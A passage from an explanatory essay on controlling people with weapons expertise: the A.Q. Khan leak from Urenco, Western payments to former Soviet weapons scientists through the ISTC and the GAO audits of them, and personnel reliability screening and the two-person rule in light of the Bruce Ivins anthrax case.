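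The understanding covered information but left each government to decide which of its people could see it, and the number with access soon grew. In 1971 British, Dutch and West German partners founded Urenco, which sells uranium enrichment. Protecting its secrets now depended on the security officers of three countries and the staff of every firm that worked for it.

### How Khan got access

One of those firms was FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam, which hired Khan in 1972. The Dutch security service looked for his name in its files and asked its Belgian counterpart, since he had studied in Belgium. Neither found anything. In 2006 the Dutch interior minister told the lower house of parliament that this had been only a search of existing records.

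*Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of the British government's file on the case, describes a series of mistakes that followed. FDO had hired Khan to work with documents classified up to secret, but his clearance for Urenco's project apparently stopped at a lower grade. (Elsewhere, the file describes him as cleared to secret.) Through a misunderstanding, his employers gave him secret centrifuge documents anyway. The treaty that set up Urenco required all three governments to approve anyone from a fourth country, but a Dutch security officer never told the joint body about Khan. The Dutch later forced the officer to retire.

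Khan spent 16 days translating details of the German machine. He also spent time in the "brain box" at Urenco's Dutch site, and people saw him in the production area with a writing pad. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them.

More thorough vetting in 1972 might well have cleared Khan too. Pakistan may not yet have looked like a country that wanted the bomb, and the British file contains no sign that he took the job in order to spy. The summary suggests that India's nuclear test in 1974 may have changed his mind about what to do with his knowledge. A clearance was also the wrong test, because it assessed whether Khan was likely to give away Dutch secrets. Nobody asked whether a citizen of a country without enrichment should be learning how to build an enrichment plant.

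Simpler controls would have done more. FDO could have kept the documents in the building, and someone could have reconsidered Khan's access after the Indian test. Most importantly, the Dutch could have followed the joint approval rule. With Klaus Fuchs, the Americans had accepted an ally's clearance without seeing the supporting evidence. Urenco's founders had a rule against this, but one official's failure to report was enough to make it ineffective.

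A ban by nationality would also have stopped Khan. When a member of parliament proposed in 2006 to keep students and researchers from certain countries out of Dutch nuclear laboratories, the economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, objected that this would exclude Indians, whom the Netherlands badly needed.

### Veerman's warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, said that Khan asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and more than once offered him a free trip to Pakistan.

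The Dutch interior ministry's review, *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021), describes less clear warnings than popular accounts, which often say that Veerman raised the alarm and his employers ignored it. In 1975 he twice phoned a director's secretary at FDO's parent company and, without giving his name, reported his suspicions of a foreign colleague. The reviewers could not establish whether he named Khan. In 1976 he raised the subject with his manager during a car journey, but only in general terms because he knew that the manager and Khan got on well. In September 1976, about nine months after Khan had left, he gave a specific account to the parent company's directors and an officer of the BVD, the domestic security service.

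Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had warned his superiors while Khan still worked there. The other records don't confirm this, and his recollections varied over the years. Dirk van Delft, who wrote a sympathetic book about him, doubts that taking Veerman seriously would have stopped Khan, but he thinks better intelligence work by the BVD might have.

Van Delft is probably right about the timing, but Veerman's information was still useful after Khan left. In the summer of 1977, Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret items. So Khan still lacked information and was asking former colleagues for it, which the authorities could have tried to stop. According to the BVD's notes of a 1979 interview with Veerman, someone at the company told him he had better burn the letter because it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got hold of it,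 but he refused.

That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. In 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that his reports had led to the dismissal. In a 2022 letter to parliament, *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie*, the interior minister expressed regret but offered no compensation because she found no evidence that the government had harmed Veerman, who had died the year before. His dismissal gave FDO employees who saw it a reason not to report suspicious colleagues.

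### Removed from the project but free to leave

In 1975 a security official at the Ministry of Economic Affairs had Khan taken off centrifuge work. A limited inquiry found no grounds for further action. Khan travelled to Pakistan at the end of the year, supposedly on holiday, and never returned to his job.

Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister at the time and later prime minister, told Dutch radio in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him, as Dawn reported in *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. In a parliamentary debate a few months later, Justice Minister Piet Hein Donner replied that Lubbers had only been speculating, and that intelligence services did not confide in economics ministers. The interior minister said that the Dutch service knew of no such request, but he would not discuss its contacts with the CIA.

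Donner's second point is weak, since an official of Lubbers's own ministry had started the action against Khan. Still, nobody has produced a document that supports Lubbers, and there is a more ordinary explanation. Donner told parliament that prosecutors needed firm evidence of a crime, which they began to get only in 1979, when Pakistan's enrichment project became known. Before that, they knew only that a foreign engineer had asked too many questions.

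If there was a plan to watch Khan, it prevented little. Surveillance could have shown governments what Pakistan was buying, but Khan already knew what Pakistan needed to buy. Pakistan ordered 6,200 steel tubes, probably for centrifuges, and Khan visited the manufacturer's factory. He could still travel to the Netherlands until 1979, when officials realised what he had done. Britain, a partner of the Netherlands in the centrifuge project, learned of the breach late. In January 1980 the MP Tam Dalyell asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had taken four years to report it, and she replied that a confidential Dutch report had examined how well officials understood the matter at the time (Hansard, 1980).

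An Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in November 1983. The appeal court annulled the verdict in March 1985 without considering whether he was guilty, because prosecutors had sent the summons to an address where he was not living. Prosecutors then dropped the case, since Pakistan would not hand him over and a new summons might not have reached him either. By 2004 the case file had disappeared. The Rijksarchiefinspectie's *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (2005), an inquiry by the archives inspectorate, could establish only that someone might have destroyed it.

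### What Khan took with him

Brinkhorst told parliament in 2006 that Khan had probably taken no blueprints. Brinkhorst thought Khan had left with knowledge of Urenco's suppliers and reconstructed much of the rest, which would explain why Khan kept writing to ask for details.

That seems too kind to the Dutch authorities. Khan had secret documents at home and was asking colleagues to photograph drawings. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, a history by Dutch critics of nuclear power, says the centrifuges that inspectors later found in Iran and Libya derived from a Dutch model called the 4M. The government's 1980 report to parliament did not mention that model. But Brinkhorst was right that the suppliers mattered. A buyer with a list of firms that can already make a difficult part to the right standard doesn't have to learn to make it. Such a list is easy to write down, so it is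 much easier to pass on than tacit knowledge.

### A laboratory that guarded itself

In 1976 Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gave Khan his own enrichment project, separate from the country's atomic energy commission. The government wanted a bomb quickly and in secret, so it let Khan buy abroad through front companies with little auditing and let his laboratory at Kahuta run much of its own security. Khan, who knew the most about the technology, therefore also had authority over people who were supposed to stop it from leaking.

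Khan's network began supplying Iran with centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987. It did business with North Korea and Libya in the 1990s, and Libya later also received drawings of a bomb. Foreign businessmen did much of the work, including Henk Slebos, a Dutch friend of Khan's who said on television that he supported a Pakistani bomb on principle. In 2005, a Dutch court convicted Slebos of export offences and sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended.

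It remains unclear how much of this Khan did on his own. Pakistan's government blamed him and a few associates. Khan said in 2008 that the army had known about a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea, which the government denied. Both Khan and the army had reason to play down their own roles. If senior officers did approve some of the deals, the laboratory's autonomy explains less of what happened, and checks on Khan's reliability would have done little to prevent those deals.

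Other countries' intelligence services broke up the network. In October 2003 American and British officials had a ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where inspectors found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. In December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes, and it handed over its equipment and evidence of who had sold it. Pakistan could no longer deny the trade, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on television. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest for five years.

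Pakistan had already begun to limit Khan's independence. In 2000 it set up a National Command Authority, whose military secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, took over supervision of the nuclear laboratories. In 2001 Musharraf moved Khan from his laboratory to an advisory post. The Division later built a personnel reliability programme, and it also monitors scientists after they retire. Officials had good reason to monitor retirees, because two former nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan in 2001.

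Outsiders cannot inspect these arrangements, so the best evidence that they work is that no similar case has come to light since Khan's. The most useful change was probably the simplest. Someone outside the laboratory now supervised its security, whereas checks on junior staff would not have constrained its director.

### Would the centrifuge have spread without them?

The physicist R. Scott Kemp argues that governments have overrated their ability to keep centrifuges from spreading. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concluded that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He also found that existing policies would not have prevented past programmes, as MIT News reported in *3 questions*.

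Kemp, quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), estimates that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

If Kemp is right, controls on centrifuge specialists lack one of the basic conditions for success, because others can learn the skill quickly. A government could watch every engineer at Urenco and still miss a team of a few dozen capable people in another country who had never met any of them. Kemp concludes that governments should address the reasons states want the bomb and rely less on denying them the means to build it. Peter Jenkins, responding in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, welcomed the debate but doubted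 that one article would settle a question that has divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

The main reply is that a state able to do something alone can still do it much faster with help. Union Carbide's study for the Atomic Energy Commission concluded that even a fairly undeveloped country could build a small secret plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so in a shorter time (National Security Archive). An engineer who has seen a working plant may even be more valuable to a small team, since he may be the most useful member of a team of twelve but adds little to a staff of thousands.

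Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, and by the early 1980s the country was enriching uranium. He had brought documents, a list of suppliers and three years' exposure to professional centrifuge builders, and Pakistan had competent engineers to put to work. Khan later promoted himself as the father of the Pakistani bomb, which slights the many others who built it, but it is hard to believe that Pakistan would have had an enrichment plant as soon without him.

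Khan's customers did less well. Iran made its first purchase in 1987 but did not announce until 2006 that it had enriched uranium for reactor fuel. An experienced colleague might have stopped its technicians from assembling rotors with bare hands. Iran also moved slowly for political reasons, so the limits of Khan's help don't explain the whole nineteen years. The network probably saved Iran time by supplying a design and sample parts that Iranian engineers would otherwise have had to develop. But the design was demanding, and Iran might have succeeded sooner with a simpler machine of its own.

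Libya bought the most complete package but got the least from it. It had ordered enough parts for thousands of centrifuges and had received drawings of a weapon, yet by the end of 2003 it had no working enrichment plant and few engineers who could have built one from the parts. Kemp's critics can point out that Libya would have had even less without Khan. They can also point out that a few more years of deliveries might have made up for the missing skill, though Libya's leaders gave up the programme before this could be tested.

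## Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay after 1991

The Soviet Union had several hundred institutes that worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles to carry them. After the country collapsed in 1991, many scientists at these institutes lost their government work or took large pay cuts. Western governments feared that people who could no longer support their families would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or terrorists.

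Nobody knew how many people this involved. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's auditors, gives an estimate of 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists, plus thousands of junior staff and technicians. In 1991 the US National Academy of Sciences put the number at risk at about 60,000. Foreign governments could not vet or watch so many people, especially when Russia was reluctant to say who they were, so they offered money instead.

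Biological weapons specialists caused particular concern because some of their skills had no civilian use. The Soviet organisation Biopreparat had developed germ weapons under civilian cover. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 Biopreparat scientists had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that wanted such weapons. Igor Domaradskij, who had helped run the bioweapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that in March 1992, desperate for work, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The next year he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia, but reportedly got no response.

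### The flight to North Korea

In February 1992 a recruiter named Anatoliy Rubtsov began looking for missile specialists in Miass, a town in the Urals. He offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month for work abroad, including in North Korea, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*. He approached local officials and claimed to have Moscow's authorisation, a Russian security official said in The Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure*.

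That October, Russian security officers at a Moscow airport stopped more than sixty people from the Makeyev missile centre who were about to leave for North Korea. The centre was cutting its budget (Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests* gives this account). Russia expelled two North Korean diplomats.

Sixty people boarding one flight were much easier for the authorities to spot than one engineer going to a conference. Even so, the operation may have only delayed some of them. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, which dates the arrests to 1993 and includes relatives in the count, reports that American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials later concluded that some of the scientists had reached North Korea. A missile that North Korea tested in 2016 appears to use the engine and many features of a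 Soviet submarine missile designed at Makeyev. This suggests that Soviet technology reached North Korea, but much of it could have arrived as drawings or parts, and experts disagree about whether Russians were still helping after the early 1990s.

### How the Center paid scientists

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It was the main program for redirecting weapons scientists to civilian work, an approach some people now suggest trying with AI researchers. The ISTC began funding projects in 1994, and a sister center in Kyiv followed a year later. GAO's 2001 report describes how the centers operated.

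A team of scientists wrote a proposal for civilian research, such as developing a cancer drug or making reactors safer. Their institute sent it to their own government, which had to approve it and certify which team members were senior weapons scientists. The Center then passed the proposal to the governments that provided the money.

American officials reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year from the two centres. They checked whether each applicant's institute was doing sensitive work with Iran, asked scientists to judge the research, and looked for military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. They preferred teams in which at least half the members were senior weapons scientists. Before one meeting in 2001, the State Department found that 92 of 148 proposals met its criteria, but it could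 fund only 31.

Once a project began, the scientists kept timesheets and their institute submitted a financial report every quarter. The Center checked the report and paid the scientists through their personal bank accounts, so their pay did not pass through the institute. The institute could receive up to a tenth of the project's cost for overheads such as heating.

Center staff visited each project at least once. They interviewed scientists in private, compared timesheets with the financial reports and looked at the results. The Pentagon's auditors also did 84 audits in 1999 and 2000, and took a technical expert on about half of them to judge whether the work matched the hours claimed. Most of the problems were small. One Ukrainian scientist had charged for time he spent in hospital, and paid the money back. At a Russian institute, some scientists could not show that they had worked the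 hours they claimed, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute resolved the problem.

The Center paid a senior scientist about $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. But even at the maximum of 220 days a year, that came to only about $400 a month, roughly a quarter of the lowest wage recruiters offered in Miass in 1992. The Center could not outbid a serious recruiter, but it could make staying at home bearable, which may have been enough for people who did not want to move their families to Pyongyang.

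### What the checks could not reach

The Center depended on the scientists' own governments to say who had weapons experience, and American officials could not verify the answers. Governments could also keep scientists out of the program. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the Center never reached the scientists Western officials knew least about.

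Auditors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, which left time to hide problems. They also had no right to ask what scientists did outside their projects. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked on them for 100 days or fewer. The agreements allowed Russian scientists to keep doing nuclear weapons research for their institutes, which was compatible with the aim of keeping them from working for countries like Iran. The greater weakness was that the Center would probably not have noticed if a scientist also worked for a foreign customer.

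By the end of 2000, American money had paid about 9,700 senior weapons scientists through the two centres, between 12 and 32 per cent of the total, depending on the estimate used. Money from all sources had reached about 21,000. Even wide coverage would not have been enough by itself, because a few people could do most of the harm. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) praised the Center but warned that it could not prevent determined espionage, and that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could cause damage.

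### The Energy Department's programmes and the 2007 audit

The US Energy Department ran two programmes of its own. Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which began in 1994, brought former Soviet institutes together with American laboratories and companies. It paid scientists for research at first and was supposed to create private-sector jobs for them later. The department had committed about $110 million to it by the end of 2000, and by April 2007 claimed to have paid 16,770 people and created 2,790 jobs. The smaller Nuclear Cities Initiative, which ran from 1998 to 2006, tried to bring civilian jobs to the closed towns where Russia developed nuclear weapons. The department had committed about $16 million to it by the end of 2000.

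GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) checked the claims about the larger programme by reviewing 207 of the programme's 929 projects, chosen to cover different regions, laboratories and costs. It found complete payment records for 97 of them. Those 97 projects had paid 6,453 people, 54 per cent of whom had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. That group received about $10 million of the $25 million paid out. Fifteen per cent of the participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

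The sample was not random, so 54 per cent may not be the right figure for the whole programme. The figure also depends on what people said about themselves. Some may have kept quiet about secret work, as officials at one American laboratory insisted when an earlier audit criticised their project. But the auditors found that the project's leader and others on it had been free to declare their backgrounds. Institutes also had a reason to exaggerate, because they knew that teams with more weapons expertise were more likely to get money. The political scientist Sharon Weiner makes this point in The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists*, and she estimates that at least half of the American programmes' resources went to people without relevant skills.

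The Energy Department approved a list of 27 people for one project, but the project eventually paid 152. Its files contained no sign that anyone had checked the others. An American laboratory official was confident that another project employed former bioweapons scientists. When the auditors visited, the Russian project leader told them that neither he nor his institute had ever worked on biological weapons. The department cancelled the project.

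The job figures were no more reliable, and the department had not independently verified any of them. Officials at one institute had reported 350 new jobs but told the auditors that no more than 160 people there had worked in the new businesses, mostly part-time. Almost a third of the 2,790 jobs were part-time.

Weiner explains in the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* that jobs were hard to create in a country with little experience of markets, whereas research grants were easy to give out and count. Programme managers could tell a sceptical Congress that they had "engaged" tens of thousands of experts. This drew the managers towards younger scientists, who were keen to work with Americans but expected to stay in the Russian weapons complex anyway. The older specialists whom the programmes were meant to help had fewer prospects in the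 new economy. Programmes in different departments also failed to share lists of the people they paid, so nobody could rule out that two programmes had paid for the same work.

### Did the grants make scientists less willing to leave?

An inefficient programme may still work if enough of the money reaches people who would otherwise have left. Ball and Gerber (2005) examined this in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* by surveying about 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea.

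Half of those surveyed had received Western grants. Another 12 per cent had applied and been turned down, and the rest had never applied. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a talk by Deborah Yarsike Ball, reports that 12 per cent of grant recipients were willing to work in one of these countries, compared with 25 per cent of the other respondents. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

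The survey gives some support for that, but it does not show that the grants caused the difference. Western funders chose whom to support, and may have preferred scientists who already had Western contacts and little interest in moving to Iran. Comparing grant recipients only with rejected applicants would have been more informative, since both groups had wanted a Western grant. A conference paper on the survey, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that Russian grants did not reduce willingness to leave. This makes it less likely that the difference arose simply because scientists who win grants are more content, but it doesn't rule out that Western funders chose scientists who were already inclined toward the West.

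The survey also missed the people who mattered most for nuclear weapons. Russia's atomic energy ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes, so they surveyed scientists at twenty others. Saying yes to a question about working in Iran is much easier than going there, and the question was about scientists working in their own field, which need not mean building weapons. The State Department paid for the survey through the programme the survey was evaluating, and Ball worked at Livermore, which took part in the Energy Department's programme.

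The results complicate the criticism that the money went to the wrong people. Weapons researchers were as likely as others to consider leaving, but older scientists were less likely to than younger ones. Each older scientist could have done more harm because they knew more about Soviet weapons, but a younger one may have been easier to tempt. Paying some younger scientists was therefore less clearly wasteful than the audit suggests, at least if they knew something worth selling.

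Few sales of secrets came to light in the decade after the collapse. Glenn Schweitzer, the Center's first executive director, wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that tens of thousands of specialists had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen in Russian cities. State funding for science had fallen by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, so most of those who left had good reason to sell what they knew. Grants may explain some of their restraint, and family ties, patriotism, fear of the security services and a lack of buyers probably do too. Any undiscovered sales would also be missing from the record.

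### Danilenko in Iran

The best-known suspected case involved a scientist whom the American programmes would have missed even if they had worked perfectly. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a foreign expert had helped Iran with work relevant to nuclear weapons. Others identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for three decades at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons institute. The agency said the expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, ostensibly to help make tiny diamonds with explosives, and had also lectured on the physics of explosions.

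Danilenko denied helping Iran's nuclear programme and said his work at the Soviet institute had not concerned nuclear weapons. Making diamonds with explosions is a real civilian process, but controlling and measuring explosions is also useful to bomb designers, so it is hard to tell whether he was hiding what he did. He may have known what his hosts wanted, or he may have taught a civilian technique that others put to military use.

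He had left his institute in 1989, two years before the Soviet collapse. Weiner points out in The Diplomat that the American programmes dealt only with people still employed at such institutes. They also tended to assume that a scientist would pass on skills by moving abroad, so they paid too little attention to conference talks and the internet.

Foreigners could also come to Russia to learn. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that training foreign specialists at institutions in the former Soviet Union was a growing part of the problem. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Paying a lecturer to stay in St Petersburg would not have prevented this kind of training.

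### How much could one person take abroad?

It is doubtful, particularly for biological weapons, that scientists could take their skills with them, although people who feared a brain drain assumed they could. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former staff of the Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, argues that such know-how belongs largely to teams and their workplaces. Growing a germ, drying it and loading it into a weapon are separate skills, and the plant needed both written instructions and specialists from older Soviet sites. A scientist from the plant who went abroad alone would have known only part of the process and lacked the colleagues who knew the rest. The North Koreans seem to have understood this problem, since they tried to hire dozens of people from one missile centre rather than one star designer.

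But a lone expert can be valuable, as Gernot Zippe was in Virginia, if the machine is fairly simple and the host already has capable engineers. An adviser like Danilenko may also save a weapons programme months on one difficult problem, even if he couldn't build a bomb himself. So Western governments probably overestimated the danger from a typical unemployed scientist, but not from a specialist whose knowledge filled a gap in an existing programme. The number of people paid, which the payment programmes often reported, is a poor measure of how much they reduced that danger. It would have been more useful to know which institutes had intact teams and which countries needed those teams' knowledge.

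### When losing scientists slows a weapons programme

Redirection was meant to keep scientists at home, but a weapons programme can also weaken when its experts leave. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argued that this happened in Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito. The United States, the Soviet Union and European countries gave its nuclear programme generous civilian help with few controls, which makes Yugoslavia a strong test of whether foreign training and equipment reliably bring countries closer to a bomb.

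Hymans concluded instead that these foreign ties made Yugoslav scientists harder to control. He borrowed the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that unhappy members of an organisation can leave it, speak up or stay loyal. Scientists with contacts and job prospects abroad were more likely to leave or speak up, and this hastened the programme's collapse. Hymans criticises Carrigan, who had warned about states that send young scientists abroad to train, for treating ordinary student exchanges as a danger. He accepts, however, that civilian help brought some countries closer to a bomb. Statistical studies he discusses also disagree. One found that civilian cooperation had on average helped weapons spread, while some calculations in another suggested the opposite.

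Hymans's argument raises the question of whether the grants to Russia should have discouraged scientists from moving to the West. Officials at many Russian and Ukrainian institutes told the American auditors that they worried about losing staff to the United States and Western Europe, and that the money helped to keep them. A Russian weapons scientist who took a civilian job in California would have been harder for an Iranian recruiter to reach than one whom an American grant kept at a weapons institute. However, Russia would hardly have agreed to support large-scale emigration, and emigration is safe only if the best offers come from countries that will not misuse the scientists' skills. North Korea had made its offer in Miass before the Center funded its first project.

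### Iraq, Libya and the Russian withdrawal

By the mid-2000s the emergency had passed. Russia's economy was growing by about 6 per cent a year, and the US Energy Department had reduced its estimate of the number of weapons experts in the former Soviet Union from 60,000 to about 35,000. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes that the auditors visited said they were paying salaries regularly and saw little risk that staff would leave for countries of concern. A Ukrainian institute had just completed a $500,000 renovation that included a marble foyer. A senior Russian atomic official said in 2007 that his country no longer needed the Energy Department's programme.

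The department had no plan for ending the programme. It was still paying for 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered ready to manage without American help. In 2004 it also began assisting weapons scientists in Iraq and Libya. A senior official described this to GAO as a way to keep the programme relevant, though both countries may well have had scientists worth redirecting. By May 2007 American laboratories had spent 97 per cent of the Libyan money on managing and overseeing the projects.

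Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the Center, and the Moscow headquarters closed in 2015. People later disagreed about whether the Center had strengthened the Russian military. A critic quoted in Lincoln Daily News (2011) thought its support for weapons institutes had probably undone any good it did. Adriaan van der Meer, who then ran the Center, credited it with building a civilian research community almost from scratch. Both could be right, because the same grant could support a scientist's civilian work and help keep a weapons institute open.

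The Center moved to Kazakhstan, which became its official host (The Astana Times, *ISTC Opens Headquarters in Kazakhstan*). In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 organisations, including the sister centre in Ukraine but not the Center in Kazakhstan (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The Ukrainian centre had by then allocated more than $470 million to nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026). It lost one of its two main donors while the war was creating new uncertainty for Ukrainian researchers.

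The Center in Kazakhstan is still active, and its board met in Armenia in October 2026. Its executive director gave its totals as more than 4,700 projects, about $1.5 billion and 85,000 scientists (Angelieva 2025, in *Kazakhstan*). The number of scientists is higher than the highest estimate of senior Soviet weapons scientists, so it must include many others. The Center now promotes scientific cooperation more generally, on subjects such as biosafety, earthquake monitoring and AI. ISTC reported that its board approved three Japanese-funded projects in December 2025, two on producing hydrogen and one on how wild cereals adapt to radioactive contamination. A Soviet weapons scientist who was 30 in 1991 turned 65 in 2026, so few of the people the Center was set up to pay are still looking for work.

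## Reliability screening in US biodefence laboratories after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators in the United States. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980. At the time of the attacks, Western governments were paying former Soviet scientists not to take their skills abroad, but such payments do not protect against someone who already works in a laboratory and has access to the spores.

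The accusation led officials to ask whether laboratories that study dangerous pathogens should screen their staff as strictly as the Pentagon screens people who handle nuclear weapons.

### The nuclear model

The Department of Defense set up its Personnel Reliability Program in the early 1960s. The current rules are in its manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended in 2022). People in "critical" posts, such as missile crews, have both access to weapons and technical knowledge of them. Those in "controlled" posts, such as the crane operators who move weapons, have access but not the technical knowledge. Cooks and clerks who have neither are outside the programme.

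A certifying official decides whom to admit after reading the candidate's background investigation and personnel file, taking medical advice on the health records, and interviewing the candidate in person. Everyone takes drug tests. People in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraph tests, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

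After that, the official has to keep monitoring members of the programme. Members agree to let officials see medical, police and credit records that cover their lives off duty as well as on. They must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. If someone is under stress or taking a strong medicine, the official can suspend them for up to three months, and can extend the suspension to a year. An official who decides that someone no longer meets the standard must explain why in writing within 15 working days, and a second official reviews the decision.

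Published figures on removals are old. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) counted about 66,500 people in the programme in 1990 and found that it permanently removed fewer than 4 per cent of its members a year, which at that size is at most about 2,700 people. The reasons included drug or alcohol abuse, negligence, serious criminal convictions and poor health.

Those reasons do not include treason. The programme mostly finds ordinary unreliability, which is common enough for supervisors to notice. The armed forces could also manage without the people it removed, because they can train another crane operator far more quickly than a weapons laboratory can train a designer.

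The programme worked less well when it relied on colleagues to speak up. A Pentagon official told GAO that reports from peers rarely alerted supervisors to a problem. In one Navy case, a serviceman killed himself on guard duty after talking to others about suicide and reincarnation. They had not reported it because he was always joking. In another, a man's colleagues knew that he carried an unauthorised handgun, drank heavily and said he would have no problem killing anyone. His supervisors never heard about it, and he killed three people and then himself. The Pentagon responded by requiring people to report colleagues, and warned that silence might cast doubt on their own reliability.

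### Two people at a time

The two-person rule depends less on judging character than reliability screening does. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or another critical item, and each of the two people present must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control centre must also confirm the launch.

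Suppose one person in a thousand would misuse a weapon. If commanders pair people at random, the chance that both members of a pair would do so is about one in a million. Pairing reduces the risk without anyone having to identify the people who would misuse a weapon. The calculation fails if the two conspire, or if one can deceive or overpower the other. Vetting therefore still matters, and the Department of Defense does not allow two people to be paired if both have only interim certification, which officials can grant before a background investigation is complete.

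The two-person rule is expensive because it requires two people for work that one could do. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane. Many airlines then began to require two people in the cockpit at all times, but German airlines had dropped the practice by 2017.

### The case of Bruce Ivins

Ivins killed himself in July 2008, when the Justice Department was about to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The government closed the case in February 2010, stating in *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* that he had planned and carried out the attacks alone.

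Ivins looked after a flask of highly purified spores that shared certain genetic mutations with the spores in the letters. He had also worked late at night in his laboratory around the time of both mailings, and investigators thought he gave no adequate explanation. But they had already spent years wrongly pursuing another scientist who had worked at Fort Detrick, Steven Hatfill, whom the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) formally eliminated as a suspect. The government paid him millions of dollars to settle his lawsuit.

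In February 2011 a National Research Council committee that had reviewed the FBI's laboratory work concluded that the science alone could not settle where the spores came from. The genetic link to the flask was weaker than the FBI had claimed. Physics Today's *Scientific evidence insufficient against Ivins in anthrax case, says independent review panel* (2011) reports that, as a result, the scientific evidence by itself did not prove Ivins guilty. The committee did not clear him, and the government's case also relied on other evidence, such as his working hours. Several members of Congress continued to doubt that he had acted alone.

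A second group, a panel of nine made up mostly of psychiatrists, examined his mental health. CBS News reported that a federal judge authorised the panel to study sealed medical records going back to 1978, two years before the Army hired him. The panel found that the records described behaviour that should have disqualified him. It also found that the Army could have discovered this behaviour, since the information was "accessible to personnel had it been pursued", as quoted by Good Morning America.

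The panel also judged that Ivins was psychologically disposed to send the letters. The Hospitalist, a medical publication, criticised the panel for an apparent conflict of interest and warned against inferring guilt from a psychological profile. The criticism is fair, because the panel's chairman had advised the FBI on the anthrax investigation. But it does not affect the panel's finding about the records. The Army had failed to look into the history of a man with access to anthrax, which was a mistake whether or not he sent the letters.

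The Army could have kept Ivins away from the spores without predicting an attack if it had followed the nuclear programme, which suspends people for being unwell without having to suspect them of anything. Reading the file would not have shown anyone that he was going to commit murder, and according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), no member of the panel believed that a bioterrorist profile exists.

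### FBI checks on everyone with access

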